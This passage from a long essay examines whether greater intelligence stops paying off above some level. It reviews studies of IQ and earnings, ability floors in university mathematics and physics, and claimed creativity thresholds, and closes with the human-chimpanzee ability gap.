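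But experts' failure at five years doesn't prove that nobody could do better, because they may all lack the same knowledge or make the same mistakes. Superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than ordinary volunteers were at 100, so the volunteers' accuracy was not the best possible. The limits of the best human forecasters may also be partly human limits, rather than limits on what can be predicted, and machine forecasters can help to test this.

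Dawson's survival question shows that better judgment may improve a forecast only slightly. Suppose someone's true chance of reaching 85 is 65 percent, and nobody can know more than that. A forecaster who says exactly 65 percent will have an average Brier score of 0.455, only slightly better than the 0.5 that anyone gets by always saying 50 percent. Being wrong by 18 percentage points, about the average error in Dawson's data, adds 0.065 to the score. Halving that error lowers the score by about 0.05, but most of the score comes from uncertainty that no amount of intelligence would remove.

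The same problem affects long plans. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of a disaster that nobody could foresee or repair. A planner who is 99 percent reliable at each step then succeeds 13 percent of the time, one who is 99.9 percent reliable succeeds 33 percent of the time, and a perfect planner succeeds only 37 percent of the time. Most of the possible gain comes from the first improvement. A good planner can raise the limit by choosing plans with fewer steps, or by keeping enough money and time in reserve to survive a disaster. Choosing a shorter plan may take intelligence, but keeping reserves also takes resources, which a cleverer planner may not have.

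## Testing whether more ability stops helping above some level

Many people think that intelligence helps only up to a point, usually an IQ of 120 or 130, and that other things decide who succeeds beyond it. Malcolm Gladwell popularized the idea in *Outliers* (2008), which put the point at about 120. The book also quoted the psychologist Liam Hudson, who thought a scientist with an IQ of 130 was as likely to win a Nobel Prize as one with an IQ of 180. If they were right, Inference A would gain a lot of support, because extra ability would already have stopped mattering within the human range, and there would be little reason to expect a much larger gap to have more effect.

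The idea is older than Gladwell. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, note that many scholars trace a version about creativity to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who could not confirm it himself. Others point to Lewis Terman's study of about 1,500 gifted children, because a high childhood score did not guarantee eminence. But eminence is so rare that nearly everyone misses it, whatever their ability. If one person in 100,000 becomes eminent, and children like Terman's have fifty times the usual chance, we should still expect fewer than one eminent person in the group.

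If ability stopped helping above an IQ of 120, a graph of average income against ability would rise until 120 and then run flat. About 9 percent of people score above 120, and those who score 150 would earn the same on average as those who score 121. Researchers can test for a flat stretch without settling whether every IQ point represents the same increase in ability.

Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, set out five shapes the line could have: straight, getting steeper, getting shallower, dipping in the middle or peaking in the middle. A line that gets shallower shows diminishing returns, but it has a ceiling only if it stops rising.

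### Four cohorts and 48,558 people

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested whether more ability stops helping above some level, using four studies that followed representative groups of Americans and Britons, the earliest from 1957. The studies covered 48,558 people in total. Each measured people's ability in youth and recorded their later work, education, health and social lives.

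Brown and colleagues found no level at which higher ability scores stopped helping and no harm from very high ones. Most outcomes either improved with ability in a roughly straight line or were almost unrelated to it. A straight line accounted for an average of 0.2 to 25.6 percent of the variation, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.04 to 0.51. Letting the line bend accounted for only another 0.1 percent on average. Larger bends usually did not reappear in another cohort or a later round of the same survey.

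An extra 0.1 percent could still reflect a ceiling, because a ceiling that affects few people would not add much more. Suppose an outcome rises by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of ability, then stops rising at the ceiling. If ability follows a bell curve, a squared term (a common way to let a line bend) would explain this much extra variation.

| Ceiling at an IQ of | Extra variation from letting the line bend |
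|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% |
| 120 | 0.34% |
| 130 | 0.04% |

So the small average bend is strong evidence against a ceiling at 100 but weak evidence about a ceiling at 130. How strong the evidence is at 120 depends on the outcome. If the outcome rises by only 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability, a ceiling at 120 would add about 0.12 percent, which is close to the average bend that Brown and colleagues found. They also didn't find the same bends repeatedly, which is more persuasive evidence against a ceiling, because a real one should bend the line in the same direction in every cohort.

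Samples also include few people with very high scores. In a representative sample of 48,558 people, we would expect about 1,100 to score above 130 and only about 65 above 145.

Gladstone and Barrett studied how ability relates to personal finances among Britons born in a single week of 1970. The children took eight tests at age 10, and the analysis covered 5,858 of them, using financial data mostly from age 46. Most of the financial measures moved in only one direction as ability rose. The main exception was borrowing. People with low scores and people with high scores both owed less than those in the middle, perhaps because low scorers had trouble getting credit and high scorers didn't need it. The finding is stronger evidence against a peak than against diminishing returns, because a measure can keep rising while the gains shrink.

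They also cite a summary of job performance research in which only 5 to 6 percent of studies found a curved relationship between ability and performance. At the usual standard of statistical significance, chance alone would produce a curve in about 5 percent of studies.

### Two ways to average the same people

The main evidence that extra ability stops raising income above some level comes from studies of people with very high pay. These studies usually average the abilities of people with a given income, but testing the claim requires averaging the incomes of people with a given ability. Average ability can level off at high incomes even while average income keeps rising with ability.

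In a hypothetical town of 1,000 men, 800 have an IQ of 100, 150 have an IQ of 115 and 50 have an IQ of 130. A good job pays €60,000 and any other job pays €30,000. Because ability helps men get good jobs, 10 percent of the first group have one, compared with 40 percent of the second and 80 percent of the third. A lottery then doubles the pay of one in ten of the men with good jobs.

| | IQ 100 | IQ 115 | IQ 130 | Average IQ |
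|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men earning €30,000 | 720 | 90 | 10 | 102 |
| Men earning €60,000 | 72 | 54 | 36 | 112 |
| Men earning €120,000 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 112 |
| Average income | €33,600 | €44,400 | €58,800 | |

The last column levels off because a lottery decided which men earned €120,000 rather than €60,000, so the higher earners are no cleverer. The bottom row keeps rising with IQ, and the second 15 points add more income (€14,400) than the first (€10,800). A man with an IQ of 130 has an 8 percent chance of reaching the top income, compared with 1 percent for a man with an IQ of 100. But sixteen times as many men have an IQ of 100, so they still outnumber the men with an IQ of 130 among the top earners.

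Average ability can even fall among the highest earners. If one of the four cleverest top earners swapped jobs with a man of average IQ who earns €60,000, the top earners' average IQ would drop to 110, but the cleverest men would still be more than five times as likely as men of average IQ to reach the top.

The blogger persistentruminator, in *IQ & Income*, recognises that the two averages differ but thinks the difference is easy to exaggerate. The blogger argues that if an IQ above 115 greatly raised people's incomes, the average IQ of high earners should be above 115 too. The town is a counterexample, because going from an IQ of 115 to 130 doubles a man's chance of the top income there, yet the top earners average 112.

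### Sweden's best-paid men

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared Swedish conscripts' test scores at age 18 or 19 with the same men's wages between the ages of 35 and 45, averaging the scores at each wage level. Across the middle of the wage range, better-paid men had clearly higher scores. Above about €60,000 a year, the average score stopped rising, at about one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1 percent scored slightly lower on average than the men just below them in pay.

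Ability also levelled off among men in the most prestigious occupations, though less clearly. According to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive abilities. These professions can still differ in ability, since one can have cleverer members than another without having more prestige. Dal Bó and colleagues found, for example, that Swedish doctors outscored politicians.

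*More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* (Hedrih, 2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that at the top of the wage distribution "cognitive ability ceases to play any role". In the invented town, ability would play no role in the lottery, but it would still affect a man's overall chance of ending up on €120,000. The Swedish finding undermines the idea that people on enormous salaries must be cleverer than people on large ones, but it does not show that a man with an IQ of 115 would have gained nothing from another fifteen points.

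Pay is also an imperfect measure of what ability can do, because the cleverest people may prefer interesting work to the best-paid work. Low (2023) says in *You're right* that Keuschnigg and colleagues acknowledge this and give academia as an example of a field that is neither the best paid nor the most prestigious. If many of the cleverest people make that choice, their pay could level off even though they could have earned more.

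### A steeper slope in Finland and Norway

Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö got a different result in *Steeper at the Top* (online 2024, print 2025), using similar records for more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the best-paid 1 percent scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the lowest-paid 1 percent. Ability rose fastest with earnings among the highest earners, and earnings rose fastest with ability among the highest scorers. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any men with the lowest scores were among the top earners.

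*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an early draft that covers only Finland, reports that men at the 80th percentile of earnings ranked at about the 60th percentile for ability on average. The average ability rank was the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings and the 80th for the best-paid 1 percent. Of these best-paid men, 29 percent had the highest score on the military's nine-point scale. In Sweden, the share with the highest score stopped rising at the 90th percentile of earnings and fell steeply above the 97th.

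Terviö also averaged earnings at each level of ability, a direct test for a ceiling. The men's average earnings rank rose in an almost straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, and slightly faster above that. The steeper rise at the top was more obvious when earnings were measured in euros. The top 1 percent of scorers had wages in the top 1 percent of all Finnish wages in 11 percent of the years studied.

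The title *Steeper at the Top* suggests that ability becomes more valuable at high levels, but some of the steepness comes from using percentiles. On a bell curve, the 50th and 51st percentiles are only 0.025 standard deviations apart, while the 98th and 99th are 0.27 apart. Even a straight-line relationship will therefore look steeper near the top when the graph's horizontal axis shows percentiles.

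A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose ability and earnings ranks are each converted to a bell curve, and the two are then related by a straight line with a correlation of 0.375. The best-paid 1 percent would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in earnings, so they should average one standard deviation above the mean in ability, as they do in Finland and Norway. Their average ability rank should be about 77, and men at the 90th percentile of earnings should average about 64. Terviö's figures were 80 and 68. So most of the Finnish pattern looks like a straight line that continues to the top. Terviö reports that the line also gets steeper when the variables are in standard deviations, which suggests that the relationship is not quite straight, but this steepening depends on how the test spaces its scores.

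On this evidence, the slope doesn't flatten within the range the Finnish test can measure. The evidence only modestly supports the idea in Inference B that the advantage from ability grows faster and faster.

### Why the countries might differ

The Swedish and Finnish curves are very similar below the top tenth of earners. In both countries, average ability is almost level up to about the 40th percentile of earnings, then begins to rise. Whatever causes the difference between the curves must affect only the top tenth, so most explanations are hard to defend.

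| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the main sample | 59,387 | about 336,000 in the strictest version |
| Share of native-born men with test scores | 94% | 80% |
| Ages at which earnings were measured | 35 to 45 | 35 to 45 |
| Income included | wages | wages and business income |
| Ability of the top tenth of earners | flat, then slightly lower | rising |

Age is an unlikely explanation, because the earnings were measured at the same ages. The blogger persistentruminator suggested that high ability raises earnings only after ten or twenty years of work, and that the Swedish study measured men's earnings too early in their careers. This relied on a guess that most of the Swedes were born between 1968 and 1984. But the study covered earnings up to age 45, and a man born in 1984 will not reach that age until 2029, so he could not have been included.

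Coarse test scores are a bigger problem in general, but they don't explain the disagreement either. Both militaries summarise a man's results as a whole number from 1 to 9, with each step covering half a standard deviation. In principle, everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of about 126, gets a 9. Men with IQs of 127 and 160 therefore get the same score, so the scores can't be used to test for a ceiling at 130. However, Terviö repeated the Finnish analysis with much finer scores, and the curve hardly changed.

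The Finnish curve was steep even though the wage data were capped, which would tend to flatten the curve near the top. Statistics Finland, the national statistical agency, replaces every wage in the top 1 percent with the median wage of that group, making very high earners harder to tell apart. Among the best-paid 1 percent of men, this affected almost 90 percent of the yearly wages.

The Swedish sample is smaller, but large enough to detect a difference of this size. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) points out that the top 1 percent is only about 590 men. With that many men, the margin of error on their average ability is about 0.08 standard deviations. If Sweden followed the straight line that fits Finland, average ability would rise by about half a standard deviation between the 90th percentile of earnings and the top 1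 percent. Chance could easily explain the small dip among the best-paid Swedes, but not the plateau.

How the Swedish researchers chose their sample may matter more. According to a passage from the study quoted by Wash Park Prophet, it includes men who joined the labour force between 1991 and 2003. A man born in 1962 was already about 29 in 1991, so the rule, read literally, would admit him only if he started full-time work unusually late, perhaps after a long education. Terviö's main sample covered tested Finnish men born between 1962 and 1974, whenever they started work. Late starters could have a different pattern at the top from other men, but it is not obvious why they would match the Finns so closely everywhere else.

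Tax avoidance could also remove able men from the top of the wage records. *The ability gradient in tax responsiveness* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2021) studied how Swedes respond to a point where the tax rate on extra income jumps. Men in the top tenth for ability reacted twice as strongly as the average man, mainly because able owners of incorporated businesses reclassified their pay as capital income, which Sweden taxes at a lower rate. A study of wages would miss that income. But Terviö notes that Finnish tax rules encourage similar reclassification, and leaving out business income made little difference to the Finnish results.

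Terviö also considered how hard the men tried on the test, which Swedes took before military service and Finns took in their first weeks of service. If future top earners in Sweden were unusually likely to take the test carelessly, their scores would understate their ability, but there is no direct evidence that they were. Terviö could not think of an economic reason for the two countries to differ and called the difference a mystery.

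The Finnish and Norwegian results seem the better general guide because they agree with each other and come from much larger samples. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024), in *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*, also published a replication package, which makes the analysis easier to check. Sweden may still be a real exception, but the Swedish plateau is in the average ability of men at each wage, which can level off even if men with more ability keep earning more.

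In another Swedish study, Bastani and colleagues compared the incomes of nearly 1.2 million men at different levels of ability, but they summarised each relationship with a single slope, which could hide a bend at the highest scores.

### Differences within the top 1 percent

Finding out whether more ability stops helping above an IQ of 130 requires many people above that level and a test hard enough to tell them apart. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, had both. It gave children of about 12 or 13 the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test for students about five years older. Children who got everything right on their school tests could get widely different scores on the SAT.

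The researchers followed the children into adulthood and compared the top and bottom quarters of the top 1 percent. On an IQ scale, the top 1 percent starts at about 135, its bottom quarter would end at about 136.5, and its top quarter would start at about 142. If differences in IQ above 130 didn't matter, the two groups should have done equally well.

The top quarter went on to have more doctorates, patents and scientific publications. Wai and Brown report that the study linked early scores to patents, publications and university tenure, and that creative achievement kept rising in a straight line with ability even among its exceptionally able participants. This is strong evidence against a ceiling, because any link with ability is hard to find in a group whose members differ so little in ability.

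An extremely high score at 13 may get a child into advanced classes and better universities, which could account for some of the child's later success. The children also came from searches for mathematical talent, and many of the outcomes were scientific. So the results suggest that the benefit of mathematical ability in science does not stop near 130, which addresses Hudson's remark about Nobel Prizes fairly well. They are less informative about running a company or winning an election.

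Finnish patent records show the same pattern across a whole population. Terviö cites research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who matched the records to the military's test scores. The share of men who were inventors rose all the way up the scale of the visuospatial test, which uses puzzles like those in IQ tests, from less than 1 percent of men below the median to about 7 percent of men with the highest score.

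Even so, 93 percent of the top scorers were not inventors, and top scorers may be a minority of inventors. Suppose that one man in a hundred gets the highest score and that half a percent of men below the median invent something. In a group of 10,000 men, the 100 top scorers would include 7 inventors and the 5,000 men below the median would include 25. Someone who met only the inventors might rightly conclude that a high score was unnecessary, even though a top scorer would be fourteen times as likely to become an inventor as a man from the lower half.

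### When a leader is too far ahead

Leaders may be an exception. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in 1985 that groups prefer a leader who is cleverer than they are, but not so much cleverer that they can't follow them. In his model, the ideal leader is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average.

John Antonakis, Robert House and Simonton tested this in 2017 on 379 managers in multinational companies. The managers took a short intelligence test, and people who worked with them rated how they led. The ratings improved with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and got worse above it, an inverted U that Brown and colleagues did not find in people's lives generally.

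But the ratings measured how managers seemed to their colleagues, not how well their teams or companies did. A manager whose explanations are hard to follow may still make better decisions. There were also far fewer managers well above an IQ of 120 than near it, so the curve's decline is less certain than its rise. Selection may also distort the curve. If companies promote some very clever people despite poor social skills, cleverness and good leadership could look negatively related among managers, like height and skill in the NBA.

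Evidence about who gets to lead is more favourable to high ability, though it doesn't settle where the peak is. Bastani and Waldenström cite research in which abler people were more likely to become chief executives. The average Swedish member of parliament scores about 113, close to 118, the best score for leading a population with an average of 100 in Simonton's model. But the politicians' average would also be modest if voters had few people with very high scores to choose from. The average can't distinguish between these explanations, for the same reason that the average IQ of the town's top earners doesn't show how much a high IQ helps.

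Simonton's limit also rises with the group's average IQ, so it isn't a fixed ceiling at 120. In his model, the ideal leader has an IQ of about 118 for followers who average 100, and about 143 for a team of researchers who average 125. The model implies that being far more intelligent than your followers can make it harder to win their support, at least if you can't explain things more simply or find a good spokesman. Inventors depend much less on being understood by everyone, and in the Finnish patent records the highest scorers were the most likely to invent.

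## Testing for minimum levels, and spotting false thresholds

A task may require a minimum level of ability even if extra ability keeps helping above that level. Such a minimum would matter to the dispute because effort, money and luck could not make up for falling below it. If some tasks are beyond some people for this reason, there may be others that no person can do but a much abler mind could.

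A floor can be strict, meaning that nobody below it ever succeeds, or practical, meaning that success below it is possible but very rare. A single exception disproves a strict floor. The Swedish military's minimum score for leadership positions was strict because the military enforced it. A strict floor is much harder to prove when no rule enforces it. *Questionable necessity effects on creativity in the workplace* (Sorjonen, Melin and Melin, 2026) points out that proving all swans are white would mean looking at every swan.

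### Mathematics and physics students in Oregon

*Data Mining the University* (Hsu and Schombert, 2010) compared students' SAT scores with their later average grades in advanced courses in their major, using University of Oregon records from 2000 to 2004. In most subjects, some students with low SAT scores did very well. But in mathematics and physics, nobody with an SAT mathematics score below about 600 averaged above 3.5, which is midway between a B and an A and roughly what doctoral programmes require. The researchers estimate that about 85 percent of the population would score below 600, so that score corresponds to an IQ of about 116.

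Hsu and Schombert called this "modest evidence" for a floor, which seems right. They had only 60 mathematics majors and 77 physics majors. If the scores followed bell curves, about 29 of these students were below 600. A straight line with ordinary scatter and no floor predicts that about three of them would average above 3.5. Finding none is a little surprising, but even if each student had a 10 percent chance of averaging above 3.5, all 29 would miss about one time in twenty. The researchers also chose 600 after seeing the data, which makes it easier to find a region with no successes.

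The paper found no floor in other subjects. The sociology result is weak evidence of a contrast, because roughly 650 sociology majors scored below 600, which gave far more chances for an exception. Chemistry is a fairer comparison because it had only about 32 majors below 600, and it still showed no floor.

A follow-up paper, *Nonlinear Psychometric Thresholds for Physics and Mathematics* (Hsu and Schombert, 2010), explained how a floor could arise even if ability has a smooth effect. In a year-long introductory physics course, the chance of getting an A in any one term rose steadily with SAT score. But a student typically needs at least eight A's in 16 advanced courses to average above 3.5. If grades in those courses are independent, the chances of getting at least eight A's are as follows.

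| Chance of an A in one course | Chance of at least eight A's in 16 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006% |
| 20% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 40% | 28% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 86% |

Lowering a student's chance of an A in one course from 40 to 20 percent makes eight A's forty times less likely. This is similar to how errors compound in long plans, and it would create a minimum level in practice without any sudden change in what students can understand.

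However, the calculation assumes that everyone with the same SAT score has the same chance of an A, and some students work harder than others. Suppose half the students with a certain score have a 5 percent chance in each course and the other half have a 35 percent chance. The average is still 20 percent, but about 8 percent of the group would get eight A's, instead of 0.7 percent. The minimum is therefore probably less strict than the table suggests, especially for determined students.

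Hsu and Schombert also left open whether the SAT score reflects general ability or preparation. If it mostly reflects preparation, a year of extra mathematics before university might bring some students above the minimum level.

### The test at 31 institutions

*Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* (Zhou, Kuncel and Sackett, 2024) repeated the test with students from 31 American institutions. Two of 628 mathematics majors (0.3 percent) and nine of about 530 physics majors (1.7 percent) had scored below 600 and had a grade average above 3.5. This means 600 is not a strict floor, but the exceptions were so rare that the researchers considered the original finding replicated and described quantitative ability as "virtually necessary".

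Those percentages make success below 600 look rarer than it was, because most of the students had scored far above 600 and could not have been exceptions. If the scores followed bell curves, about 55 mathematics majors and 45 physics majors scored below 600. About 4 percent of those mathematics majors and about 20 percent of those physics majors therefore averaged above 3.5. A straight line with ordinary scatter would predict about six exceptions in mathematics and eight in physics. On this estimate, physics shows no sign of a floor. Mathematics has fewer exceptions than the line predicts, but chance would produce a shortfall that large a little less than one time in ten.

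Zhou and colleagues also looked at 47,238 students taking organic chemistry, a course with a reputation for difficulty.

| SAT mathematics score | Students | Share who got an A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 400 | 277 | 3% |
| 400–500 | 2,906 | 6% |
| 500–600 | 12,843 | 10% |
| 600–700 | 21,050 | 17% |
| 700–800 | 11,114 | 28% |

Each step down the scale cuts the share who get an A by between two fifths and a half. Low scorers rarely get an A, but there is no score at which their chances suddenly collapse. A practical floor could be set at 400 or 500, depending on how rare an A must be below it.

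### Measuring an empty corner

Zhou and colleagues also used necessary condition analysis, which the management researcher Jan Dul introduced in 2016 to find conditions that are necessary for success but don't guarantee it. Researchers plot each person's ability on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical axis. If people with low ability never do very well, the upper left corner of the graph is empty. Researchers draw a line along the upper edge of the points and divide the empty area above it by the area of the rectangle that the data span. The result is an effect size, d, between 0 and 1.

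Sorjonen and Melin (2019), in *Predicting the Significance of Necessity*, give an example in which both scales run from 1 to 9. People with the lowest ability score never get above 3 on the outcome, and the limit rises by one for each extra point of ability. This leaves an empty corner of 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 of the graph's 64 squares, so d, the empty share of the graph, is 0.33.

Zhou and colleagues found a d of 0.09 for both mathematics and physics, and 0.03 for organic chemistry. Under Dul's guidelines, anything below 0.1 is small. *Publications about misinterpretations and critique on NCA*, a page from ERIM, the Dutch research institute behind the method, suggests a minimum of about 0.1 for concluding that something is necessary. The results for mathematics and physics are just below that minimum.

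The method can also find an effect where there is no floor. The upper left corner contains only people with low ability and great success. Suppose 2 percent of people have low ability, 2 percent are very successful, and the two are unrelated. Only one person in 2,500 would have both, so the corner would usually be empty in a sample of 500.

Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin (2017), in *Necessity as a Function of Skewness*, tested this with 245,000 artificial data sets in which the two measures were unrelated, varying how lopsided (skewed) the scores were. Their formula gives an average d of about 0.05 with no skew, and about 0.50 when a few people score far below the rest on ability and a few score far above the rest on the outcome. Skew alone could have produced the effects of 0.21 and 0.30 that other researchers had reported for childhood intelligence and creative achievement.

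ERIM accepts that skewed data can leave the corner empty, but notes that the method now includes a significance test to catch this. The test shuffles the outcomes among the people many times and checks whether the corner is emptier in the real data than in the shuffled data. This deals with the problem when the two measures are unrelated. But an ordinary correlation also leaves the corner emptier, because few low scorers do very well when success rises with ability.

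In *Adding some rigor to Necessary Condition Analysis*, Sorjonen and Melin (2025) therefore compared 25 published effects with those the same correlations would produce without any floor. Twenty of the published effects were no larger. This is the right comparison for telling a floor from a slope, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect size d depends closely on the correlation. The criticism also weakens the case for a floor in creativity. In *Is creativity without intelligence possible*, Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016) analysed eight studies with 12,255 people and concluded that creativity requires a minimum of intelligence, but an empty corner of the scatterplot can't establish that on its own.

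### The creativity threshold that keeps moving

A related claim is that creativity rises with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and is unrelated to it above that. Researchers usually test this by asking people to think of unusual uses for an object, such as a can or a hairdryer, and counting the answers or rating their originality. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) found an average correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and performance on such tasks across 112 studies.

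Many early studies split their samples at an IQ of 120 and compared the correlations on each side. This can suggest a threshold when there is none. Suppose the relationship is a straight line with a correlation of 0.25 in the whole population. IQ varies less among people above 120 than among those below, so range restriction would reduce the correlation to about 0.10 above 120 but only to about 0.21 below. In a sample of 400, only about 36 people would score above 120, far too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.10 from zero. A researcher could therefore easily find a significant correlation below 120 and none above.

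Later researchers used a computer to search for the break. Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (*The relationship between intelligence and creativity*, 2013) found breaks at IQs of about 85, 100 and 120, depending on how they scored the answers, but none for people's actual creative achievements. Shi, Wang and colleagues (*Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, 2017) found breaks at 109 and 117 among Chinese children. Repeykova, Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy (*Unravelling the tapestry*, 2025) found one at 128 among 53 students in Russia and one at 100 among 53 students in the United Arab Emirates. They advised caution, and only nine of the students in Russia were above their group's break and four of those in the Emirates were below theirs.

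A program that fits a bent line to data will always find a best place for the bend, and in a small sample a few people's scores can determine where it falls. A real threshold in how intelligence supports creativity should appear at roughly the same level of intelligence in each sample. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, used three methods and found no threshold in two data sets of more than 430 people each. They also note that Guilford originally claimed only that a high IQ was almost a necessary condition for creativity.

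### How low effort can create a threshold

Even a statistically significant break may not be real. Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019), in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, were suspicious of a few measured IQs of about 60 in the study by Jauk and colleagues. That study had recruited people through a local newspaper and a university mailing list, which are unlikely to reach many people with an intellectual disability. Perhaps some of the volunteers had come for the money and hardly tried. Sorjonen and colleagues simulated how such low effort would affect the results.

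1. They gave each of 400 imaginary people a true IQ, with an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 15.
2. They gave each person a true creativity score that had nothing to do with IQ. The two scores correlated at −0.04, which is effectively zero.
3. They gave each person a number between 0 and 1 to represent a disturbance, such as low effort, illness or trouble with the language. Most people got a number close to 1, meaning little disturbance, but a few got much lower ones.
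4. They multiplied both true scores by this number to get the measured scores. For example, someone with a true IQ of 120 and a true creativity score of 100 would get 114 and 95 if the number was 0.95, but 72 and 60 if it was 0.6.
5. They searched the measured scores for the point where the slope changed most.

Measured IQ and creativity correlated at 0.31 although the true scores were unrelated. The search found a significant break at an IQ of exactly 120. The correlation was 0.32 below the break and −0.09 above it, which was not significantly different from zero.

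The break appears because a low score can come from low ability or low effort, while a high score usually needs both. Many of the people with low measured IQs were heavily disturbed, which lowered their creativity scores too. Hardly anyone with a high measured IQ was heavily disturbed, so the scores in that group correctly showed no relationship between IQ and creativity. The usual statistical checks did not detect the problem.

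Sorjonen and colleagues repeated the simulation thousands of times with different settings. False thresholds were most common when the true correlation was weak and the sample was large, so collecting more data makes the problem worse. The simulation doesn't prove that disturbance caused any particular published result, and nobody knows how common serious disturbance is. Multiplying an IQ by 0.6 is artificial, since IQ has no true zero, but it is a reasonable stand-in for doing much worse than one could.

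The largest recent study may have this problem. Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, tested 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 from an enrichment programme in Hong Kong. They found no significant break at an IQ of 120, but a computer search found one at 102. Each extra IQ point went with about 0.10 more ideas below the break and 0.03 more above it, which is diminishing returns rather than a ceiling.

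The evidence for a sharp break is weak. On a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity, the bent line beat the straight one by only about 2 points, and the researchers treat differences above 6 to 10 as strong evidence. The break also fell from an IQ of 110 among the youngest children to 95 among the oldest students. The students' average IQ was 120, yet some scored as low as 40, which looks more like disturbance during testing than low ability. Chiang and colleagues drew 300 random resamples of their data and the break stayed close to 102, but the resamples would also include students who had not tried, so they can't rule out low effort as a cause of the break.

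A shared disturbance, such as a bad day that lowers both scores, is mainly a problem when people take both tests on the same occasion. It is unlikely to explain the plateau in Swedish earnings, because having a bad day when tested at 18 does not lower a conscript's pay at 40.

### Limits of the tests and of who takes them

A test that is too easy can create a false ceiling. If everyone with an IQ above 110 gets full marks on a reading test, the graph of reading scores against IQ goes flat above 110, although some of those people may read far better than others. There can also be a false floor if the test is so hard that everyone below some level scores zero. As Weiss and colleagues point out, ability tests also usually have few questions suited to people at the extremes, so differences among the highest scorers depend more on luck. This weakens correlations at the top even if ability matters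 just as much there.

Self-selection can create a false threshold or hide a real one. Many students in Oregon started physics and later switched to another subject, and Zhou and colleagues counted only those who were still majoring in mathematics or physics in their fourth year. When low scorers leave or never enrol, the upper left corner of the graph may be empty just because there are so few of them. But the low scorers who stay may be unusually hard-working, or may have had a bad day when they took the SAT. Their success would then make the subject look more accessible than it is to a typical student with the same score. The losses can be large. In one study that Zhou and colleagues cite, only 16.5 percent of students who entered college hoping to study medicine completed the courses that medical schools require.

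### Why one task can have a sharp threshold and a career a gentle slope

Some sharp changes are real but apply only to a single task. Test designers often describe the chance of success on a task as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is a person's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a controls how sharply the task separates people. Suppose the scale is in standard deviations and a is 2. A person one standard deviation below the task's difficulty succeeds 12 percent of the time, and a person one standard deviation above it succeeds 88 percent of the time. If a is 5, the figures are 0.7 and 99.3 percent. The chance never reaches zero, so the formula describes a practical floor, not a strict one.

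Most outcomes depend on many tasks of different difficulty. The last column of the table gives the average success rate on five tasks with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, where *a* is still 2.

| Ability in SDs from the average | One task of average difficulty | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 13% |
| −1 | 12% | 30% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 88% | 70% |
| +2 | 98% | 87% |

The average rises almost linearly, by about 18 to 20 percentage points for each standard deviation. The averages alone show no threshold, although each of the five tasks has a fairly sharp one. A career involves thousands of tasks, so pay or job performance can rise gently with ability even if some problems are almost impossible for one person and easy for another. This weakens Inference A, which treats gentle slopes in pay and position as a sign that ability is never decisive.

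The average score rises steadily only while there are harder tasks left to master. In this example, going from two to three standard deviations above average adds 10 points, but going from three to four adds only about 2, because the hardest task has a difficulty of 2. Adding harder tasks would remove this flattening.

Combining tasks can also make a threshold sharper. Averaging results across tasks smooths out the sudden jumps on individual tasks, but requiring many successes, such as eight A's in 16 courses, turns a gradual rise in success with intelligence into a steep one.

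### A checklist for claimed thresholds

- How many people were near the supposed threshold? If none of 29 people succeeded, the true success rate could still be 10 percent.
- Would a straight line with ordinary scatter produce the same pattern? Comparing the data with no relationship at all is too easy a test.
- Did the researchers choose the cut point before they saw the data, and does it appear in the same place in a new sample?
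- Could both tests tell people apart on each side of the threshold?
- Could low effort, illness or confusion have lowered both scores at once?
- Who dropped out or never took part?
- Does success mean doing one task, doing well on average, or succeeding many times in a row?

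## Drawing on the gap between humans and other animals

Humans and chimpanzees seem to differ in ability far more than people differ from one another, so arguments about very large gaps often start with chimpanzees. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, put the human brain at roughly three times the size of a great ape's. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only about six million years ago. Yet humans now decide where chimpanzees can live and whether the species survives. Supporters of Inference B conclude that a fairly modest improvement in brains gave one species control over another, and that a mind as far above people as people are above chimpanzees might control people just as easily.

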